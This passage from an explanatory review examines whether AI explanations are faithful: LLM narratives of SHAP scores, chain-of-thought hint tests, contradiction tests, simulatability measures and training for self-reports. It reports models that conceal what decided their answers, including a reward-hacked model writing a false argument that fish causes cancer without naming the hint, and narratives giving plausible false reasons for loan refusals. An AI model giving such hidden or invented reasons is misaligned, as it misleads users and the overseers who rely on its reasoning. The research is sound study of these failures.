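The total of 217 may be considerably too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o about 10 that it had counted as relying on the chain of thought. Most of these used the reasoning for something else, such as a training signal, and made no explicit claim about interpretability. If that sample is typical, about 100 of the 217 should not have been counted, before allowing for any papers GPT-4o missed.

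### Narratives written from attributions

Van den Bulck and colleagues checked narratives written by five language models against the SHAP scores in the models' prompts. The narratives explained 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. The table shows how often the narratives gave the correct feature value, direction of influence and order of importance.

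| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors of direction, the narrative attributed the unfavourable decision to a feature that had helped the person. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In data on Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's narratives presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Women in the data were more likely than men to have one to five years of experience, so they received more of these false explanations.

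Other errors arose when the scores in the prompt didn't explain the decision. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three scores pointed towards passing. This could happen because the school's hypothetical rule assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failing above 10%. An accurate letter could have explained that the main factors were favourable but the threshold was low. Both Mistral models instead described strengths as weaknesses, in one case writing that students who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past.

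The two strongest models made few mistakes of this kind, so better models may largely solve the problem. Software can also catch many of the remaining errors. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, direction and value that a narrative gives for each feature, compares them with the SHAP table and sends mismatches back for correction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also recommend checking narratives, because they can omit or invent causes even when the attributions are faithful.

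Such checks cannot find errors in the scores themselves. For the lender whose model uses only income, a letter based on observational SHAP would pass even though it presented income and debt as equally responsible for the decision.

### The case for narratives

Some researchers value narratives mainly because they help the reader. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that people understand events through stories and have to work out the story themselves when given a list of scores. They want explanations to have a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary, and propose seven measures of these qualities.

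One of the measures tests whether the order of the sentences matters. It uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

continuous structure rate = (perplexity after shuffling the sentences − original perplexity) / original perplexity

In one example, a model classifies a 22-year-old who wants to borrow 3,632 euros as a good credit risk. Shuffling a narrative about this decision raises its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative increase of 0.52. For a plain list of the same SHAP scores, the relative increase is 0.40. The measure of cause and effect is based on how often the text uses any of 19 expressions, such as "as a result" and "therefore".

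These measures assess only form. They count a "therefore" even when the inference is false, and an invented connection can improve the continuity score. The example narrative describes a model that starts with the credit amount, then uses the applicant's age as a counterweight and builds on that shift. SHAP averages over every possible order of the features, so its scores contain no such sequence. The narrative makes the scores easier to follow by adding steps that nobody observed.

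*Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) openly puts the reader's understanding ahead of fidelity to the algorithm. It proposes "Explanatory AI", which explains why an output makes sense and leaves how the model arrived at it to existing methods. If a system recommends changing a patient's medication, for example, the clinician needs the medical reasoning, and a score of +0.15 for kidney function is of little use. The proposal draws on research about how people explain things to each other and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts.

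Meske and colleagues intend Explanatory AI to complement methods like SHAP. They suggest a loan officer might use feature scores to satisfy the regulator and Explanatory AI to explain the decision to the applicant. I think this example shows the danger of the approach, because the applicant has the most reason to ask what the model did but gets the explanation less closely connected to it.

Sarkar also sees a use for exoplanations. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula needs to know how the formula works, and an account of the network would only confuse them. He suggests that when users ask a model to explain itself, it should say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly want doctors to receive the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and decide for themselves. They warn that people often find self-explanations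 persuasive even when the prediction is wrong, and that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation.

This advice works best when the reader can check the argument without knowing anything about the model. A user can test a formula, and a doctor can judge whether weak kidneys are a reason to lower a dose, whatever led the system to suggest it. The refused applicant can't check a letter that gives debt as the reason in this way, because its truth depends entirely on what the lender's model did.

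## Testing narrative explanations against behaviour

Anyone who can run the lender's model can test the explanation in the refused applicant's letter. They can plant a reason in the input and see whether the explanation mentions it, damage the explanation and see whether the answer changes, or use the explanation to predict what the model will do in another case. Researchers have tried all three tests on language models that explain their own answers, and the results are not entirely consistent.

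### Planted cues

An explanation is hard to grade when nobody knows the model's true reasons. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting a hint, so that they know one of the causes. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. In those cases the hint made the difference, so an explanation that never mentions it has left out a cause.

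Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biased worked examples in the prompt, such as a series where the correct option was always the same letter. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

Those models produced a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. Reasoning models, which came later, are trained to write a long one before every answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to test two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata that contained the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could see the correct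 answer.

Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The Anthropic researchers also rewarded Claude in training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Claude learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a medical question asked what increases the risk of cancer, and a hint pointed to fish. Claude wrote a long argument that fish increases the risk and never mentioned the hint.

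These results are good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, because few real questions come with a planted hint. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer them without writing any reasoning. The researchers suggest that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on.

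A model can also pass the test with a poor explanation. The test checks only the planted cause, so a chain of thought that mentions the professor but gets everything else wrong still counts as a success.

### Damaged and shortened reasoning

Another approach is to change the explanation itself. In 2023 Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning written before it. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and interfered with the chain of thought in four ways:

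1. They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately.
2. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a language model reword the reasoning.
4. They replaced all of it with rows of dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The original question was still in its input, so in this case the model was clearly using the written steps.

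The model used its chains of thought much more on some tasks than on others. On algebra problems like this one, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. This makes sense, because the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain of thought, while on algebra the reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

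The other two changes tested whether something besides the reasoning's content makes it helpful. Rewording barely affected accuracy, so the choice of words probably didn't encode useful information beyond its meaning. The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly, although such filler has helped other models.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using the simpler measure of how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

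### What an unchanged answer means

This conclusion assumes that reasoning is probably unfaithful if it doesn't change the answer, but such reasoning can be faithful. Somebody who knows the answer to 7 × 8 by heart can still correctly explain how they know it, and Lanham and colleagues themselves note that reasoning a model produces after reaching its answer can be faithful.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, argue that the measure mostly reflects how good a model is at the task. They repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models and found a complication. Weak models often favour a particular letter whatever the question says, so they give the same answer twice for a reason unrelated to reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked again without a chain of thought,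 and divided:

corrected score = (share of answers that stay the same with a chain of thought) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

A higher score on the measure is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. The scores had almost no relationship with accuracy before the correction (R² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), but a strong one afterwards (R² = 0.74).

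The correction may partly explain that relationship. Suppose a weak model picks the same letter 80% of the time when it reasons first, and also 80% of the time when the options are shuffled. Its corrected score is 0.8/0.8 = 1. An accurate model follows the right answer to its new position, so with four options it picks the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time. If 90% of its answers stay the same with a chain of thought, its score is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Accurate models therefore get high scores largely because the denominator is small. Bentham and colleagues are still right to doubt the measure, but the 0.74 is weaker evidence against it than it appears.

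*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that unchanged answers are a good measure of unfaithfulness. When models strongly favoured one answer from the start, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak. If this holds, counting unchanged answers mainly picks out questions where unfaithful reasoning is less common.

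A related measure deletes one step of reasoning at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large average change is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this score with human annotators' judgements of 633 chains of thought from two small models. In pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the faithful one scored higher only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

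The problem was worst when the models answered correctly. Chains of thought that the annotators considered faithful scored 0.23 on average, against 0.41 for those they considered rationalisations. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas one that has rationalised its answer may need every step.

Human annotators can't see a model's computation either, so their labels are not ground truth. But the researchers found the same reversal in a separate set of examples that didn't need human labels, because they had used hints to change the answers.

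They also found that checking whether an answer was wrong identified unfaithful reasoning about as well as any of the specialised scores, because 69% of the chains of thought labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. A language model that read the question and the reasoning did better, but it was much less reliable when the answer was wrong, which is when someone investigating a mistake most needs to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

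### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the results on planted cues in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A language model's computation involves a very large number of operations, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of them out, but what the text does contain may still be true.

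They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small open models, three sets of questions and three types of hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each failing chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the settings, and 60% in one. So some of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were affecting the answer.

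If a model leaves out a hint only because it is being selective, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 samples for each question and kept those in which the model chose the hinted answer. If c of n such samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

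where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Suppose 4 of 40 samples mention the professor. A single sample then has a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, but 16 samples have an 88% chance of including at least one mention.

When the hint came from a professor, the figure reached about 90% with 16 samples for one of the small models, Google's Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata, or in black squares that marked the suggested option, drawing more samples made little difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast between the hints as a sign that the method can be used to distinguish incomplete reports from unfaithful ones.

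The example with 40 samples also shows why a figure of 90% is not very reassuring. Nine out of ten explanations could still leave out the hint, and a reader usually gets only one. The measurement is also unreliable. Another language model decided which samples mentioned the hint, and when the researchers checked its decisions by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Because a set of samples counts as faithful if even one mention is reported, the chance that a false mention makes a set count as faithful rises with k. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests with a stricter criterion and got the same results, but they did not repeat this one.

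Their causal mediation analysis is more convincing. It asks how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought the model writes for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint and cₕ the chain of thought written for that version. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

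The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the new reasoning while leaving the hint out. For example, if the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 40% with only the hint and 35% with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

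With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. The indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect. With metadata, which states the answer outright, most of the influence was direct. Oddly, when a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, saw the metadata hint, the reasoning it then wrote made the hinted answer *less* likely.

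This shows that such reasoning often influences the model's answer, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. The long argument that fish causes cancer would probably also raise the probability of "fish" if somebody pasted it into a prompt without the hint, because it argues for that answer. It could do so without revealing that the model originally got the answer from the hint.

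Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But completeness is one of Barez and colleagues' four conditions for faithfulness, and the explanations in these experiments omit the cause that changed the answer.

### Contradictions without a cue

Critics can object that planted cues make the whole situation artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. They asked models plain factual questions in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. One answer must be yes and the other no. A model that gives the same answer to both can't be applying one consistent rule, even if each explanation looks sensible on its own.

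In one example, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, giving the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, this time with the explanation that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean much. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

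The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions and ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all the questions that made the same kind of comparison, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

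The last two criteria are there to separate a hidden preference for one answer from plain ignorance. Some of the results were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

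The lowest figure represents two pairs out of 4,834. It is low partly because this version of Claude often declined to answer for lack of information. When the researchers let it think for much longer, it declined less often, sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no, and its rate was slightly higher.

Arcuschin and colleagues also consider whether changing the word order changes which facts a model recalls. The contradictions could then come from honest reasoning about different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only inconsistency they found was in the facts, for instance two different release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18% of pairs across models, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. They could also partly detect the preference for yes or no in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

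They found a different fault in difficult mathematics. One competition problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

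The low rates for newer models are encouraging, but the test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it produces contradictions. If a model consistently refused loans because of applicants' postcodes but always gave their debts as the reason, the test would not detect the mismatch. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore think a chain of thought is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

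### Using an explanation to predict

Tests that rely on models making mistakes or being swayed by hints yield less evidence as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

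Their alternative is to measure how useful an explanation is for prediction. A faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision, so somebody who has read it should be better at predicting how the model will treat similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, a case that differs slightly from the first.
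3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts the first model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The improvement is then divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

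A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it made the predictions worse.

The refused loan applicant makes a small example. Her application has three counterfactuals: a higher income, a lower debt, or both. The lender refuses the first two and approves the third. A predictor with no explanation might guess that the lender will refuse each time, which is right in two cases out of three. The gain then depends on what the letter says:

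| Reason given in the letter | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The debt is too high | 2 of 3 | (2/3 − 2/3) / (1/3) = 0 |
| Either a higher income or a lower debt would be enough | 1 of 3 | (1/3 − 2/3) / (1/3) = −1 |
| Approval requires both a high income and a low debt | 3 of 3 | (1 − 2/3) / (1/3) = 1 |

The letter that blames only the debt corrects one prediction and spoils another. The test therefore catches a letter that sounds perfectly reasonable.

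Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In all but the moral dilemmas dataset, the counterfactuals were records from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoided the strange combinations that arise when software edits a record at random. Five models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

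The explanations of all 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Explanations that left every predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
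| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.2's explanations thus eliminated about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain, at 36.5%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

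For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers could compare the explanation written for the user with the full chain of thought. The shorter explanation was more useful for prediction. One likely reason is that the chains of thought were over five times as long, which made the important parts harder to find.

### Where the gain comes from

An explanation could help a predictor without containing any special knowledge of the model, just by pointing out which features a sensible judge would consider. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

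| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even Gemma, whose models don't write a chain of thought first and so had no earlier reasoning to copy from. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. This counts against Sarkar's argument that a self-explanation has no connection to the process behind the answer.

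But the table also shows that about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model given only the question and the answer. The remaining tenth doesn't have to come from introspection either. A model that tends to weight education heavily will probably do so both when it decides and when it writes an explanation, even if the explanation doesn't draw on the process that produced the decision.

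Some of the gain also came from reducing one type of error. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18% once it had the explanation. The two strongest predictors made fewer such errors to begin with, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

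### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For 5% to 15% of the counterfactuals, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label may be too harsh in some cases, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand.

In one moral dilemma, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, even though its stated principle has nothing to do with gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

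Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. All the Gemma models had negative gains on the dilemmas, as low as −30% for Gemma 3 12B, so a reader would have made better predictions by ignoring their explanations. The other datasets showed little sign of models hiding a social bias. When models predicted incomes, for example, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the person's education or occupation changed, but not if the person's sex, race or age did.

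A model's randomness explains only some of the errors in predicting its answers. If a model answers the same question differently at different times, nobody can predict it perfectly. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, but the actual gain was 36%.

The test uses only inputs and outputs, so even a perfect score would not show whether an explanation correctly describes the model's internal steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 would let anyone predict its answers to similar sums, so it would score very high despite being wrong about the steps. Likewise, a letter that states the loan rule has a gain of 1 whether the lender runs the checking program, the table program or the minimum program. This limitation may not matter to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but it matters to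 an engineer who needs to know how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, where mechanisms that gave the same outputs before may give different ones.

### Human readers

The predictors in that study were all language models, and people may learn less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. They first saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and later they also saw the model's explanation.

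With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. This is a gain of about 5% by the formula of Mayne and colleagues.

The volunteers predicted most accurately when the follow-up question depended on a criterion that the explanation had stated. In other cases a plausible detail misled them. One person read that the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that it would treat police officers as being in danger, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

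Hong and Roth gave similar tasks to two language models, whose accuracy improved by about 30 and 15 percentage points. On the questions the volunteers had also answered, language-model predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for human readers here.

This one small study is not enough to conclude that explanations don't help people. GPT-4 is an old model, and many of the follow-up questions depended on facts that didn't need to be in its explanations. An applicant's file with two changed features is a more suitable test. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is a concern in itself, because a reader who feels much surer but predicts hardly any better is less able to notice a mistake.

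### Self-explanations against post-hoc methods

None of these results shows whether a person would be better off with a post-hoc method. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for entity resolution, the common data management task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, two shops may list the same camera with different wording and details. The study covered three language models and ten datasets.

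To make the comparison fair, the researchers asked the language models for attributions for the fields or words in the two records and for counterfactuals, the same kinds of explanation that post-hoc methods produce. Running the model again can test both. For example, a counterfactual is false if the model still classifies the records as a match after the changes that were supposed to make them a non-match.

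The self-explanations were often unstable, changing with the wording of the prompt. They were also only weakly faithful, and the features they scored as important often didn't fit the counterfactual evidence. Post-hoc methods designed for matching records did significantly better.

This is unsurprising, because a self-explanation is only a guess about what would happen if the records changed. The tests also measure exactly what the post-hoc methods are built to find, so those methods have some advantage. MExGen had a similar advantage over language models' own rankings.

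The post-hoc methods require many extra runs of the model, which Teofili and colleagues consider prohibitive for large language models. Their hybrid system, Ellmer, uses the model's self-explanation to decide which changes to the records are worth testing. Its explanations were about as good as those of the post-hoc methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation. This works even if the self-explanation names the wrong field, because the tests can show that changing that field makes no difference, and Ellmer can then test another.

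## Training models to report their own workings

Ordinary training doesn't check a language model's self-explanations against the computation they are meant to describe. Researchers have recently tried to add this check. Some train a model to report the results of experiments on its own workings, and some reward explanations that agree with attributions. Others require a description of an activation to contain enough information to rebuild it.

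### Learning from experiments on the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. They ran experiments on a target model, then fine-tuned language models (continued their training on a small, specialised set of examples) to state the results in words. They asked three types of question and trained a separate explainer for each:

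1. What kind of text activates a given pattern inside the model? The answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of such patterns, with labels along the lines of "city names".
2. What happens if somebody overwrites part of the activations? The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy.
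3. Would the model give a different answer without a hint? The researchers ran it on multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: B".

For the last two types, an explainer had to predict both whether the output would change and what it would be. The table shows how often explainers got both right when the target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Explainer | Overwriting activations | Removing a hint |
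|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half of cases, but without the training Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%. Training therefore produced nearly all of the ability. Training also worked better on a copy of the target than on a different model, by 10 percentage points for overwritten activations and 25 for hints.

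Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but it doesn't require the explainer and the target to be the same model. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, its own copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the pattern labels, while the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Having activations similar to the target's seems to help. On the hint questions, a simpler explanation is that a copy with nearly the same weights can predict what the original would answer.

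The training needs few examples, which matters because labels and experiments are expensive. With 1,024 patterns per layer, less than 1% of those available, the Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores.

However, the answers are only as good as the methods that supplied them. A label for a pattern describes which texts activate it, not how the pattern then affects the output. The hint questions also name the hint, so a model could do well on them and still omit the hint when a user only asks for its reasons. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must check these reports against more rigorous methods.

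### Training for agreement with attributions

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used attributions as the standard for judging explanations. Their method scores each word of a question by how much it influenced the model's answer, then by how much it influenced the explanation. The explanation's score is the rank correlation between these two sets of word scores, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

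In one example, a model chose "windy" as the answer to a question about sailing, mainly because of words like "sails". An explanation about wind filling the sails scored 0.25, and one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08. For each question, the researchers generated five explanations and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest.

The gains were modest. On a set of common-sense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The worst explanation in each group of five rose from an average of 0.05 to 0.08, a 57% improvement but from a very low starting score. The model's accuracy barely changed. Training it to imitate the best explanations, without the bad ones for contrast, lowered its average score to 0.11.

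The benefit of this training depends on how well the attributions reflect what the model uses. In the earlier example of the lender whose model uses only income, observational SHAP assigns half the attribution to debt. Training against those scores would reward letters that use the debt figure, although the model ignores it. Comparing the letters with the scores would also become a less useful check, because agreement produced by training is not independent evidence that either is right.

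Even with good attributions, the score measures which words influenced the explanation, not whether the explanation is true. For example, a letter can draw heavily on the applicant's income and debt but falsely claim that reducing the debt would be enough.

Admoni and colleagues also found that training with LIME did little to improve agreement with integrated gradients, and vice versa. The two methods ranked the same explanation best out of five only about 20% of the time, as often as two random rankings would. They conclude that each method captures a different notion of relevance, so a developer has to choose one before training for agreement.

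### Turning activations into text

Both approaches need somebody to choose the questions or the attribution method in advance. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code, in this case an English description, and then rebuilds the input from it. The training works like this:

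1. Run the target model on a text and record its activation h for one token, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. The software inserts h into a fixed prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Give only these passages to the reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from. It produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
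4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce this distance, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

These steps don't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of snippets and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these guesses. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of the guesses.

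The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing h̄, not that 70% of the statements are true.

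The descriptions have already been useful to engineers. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

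### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction Δ:

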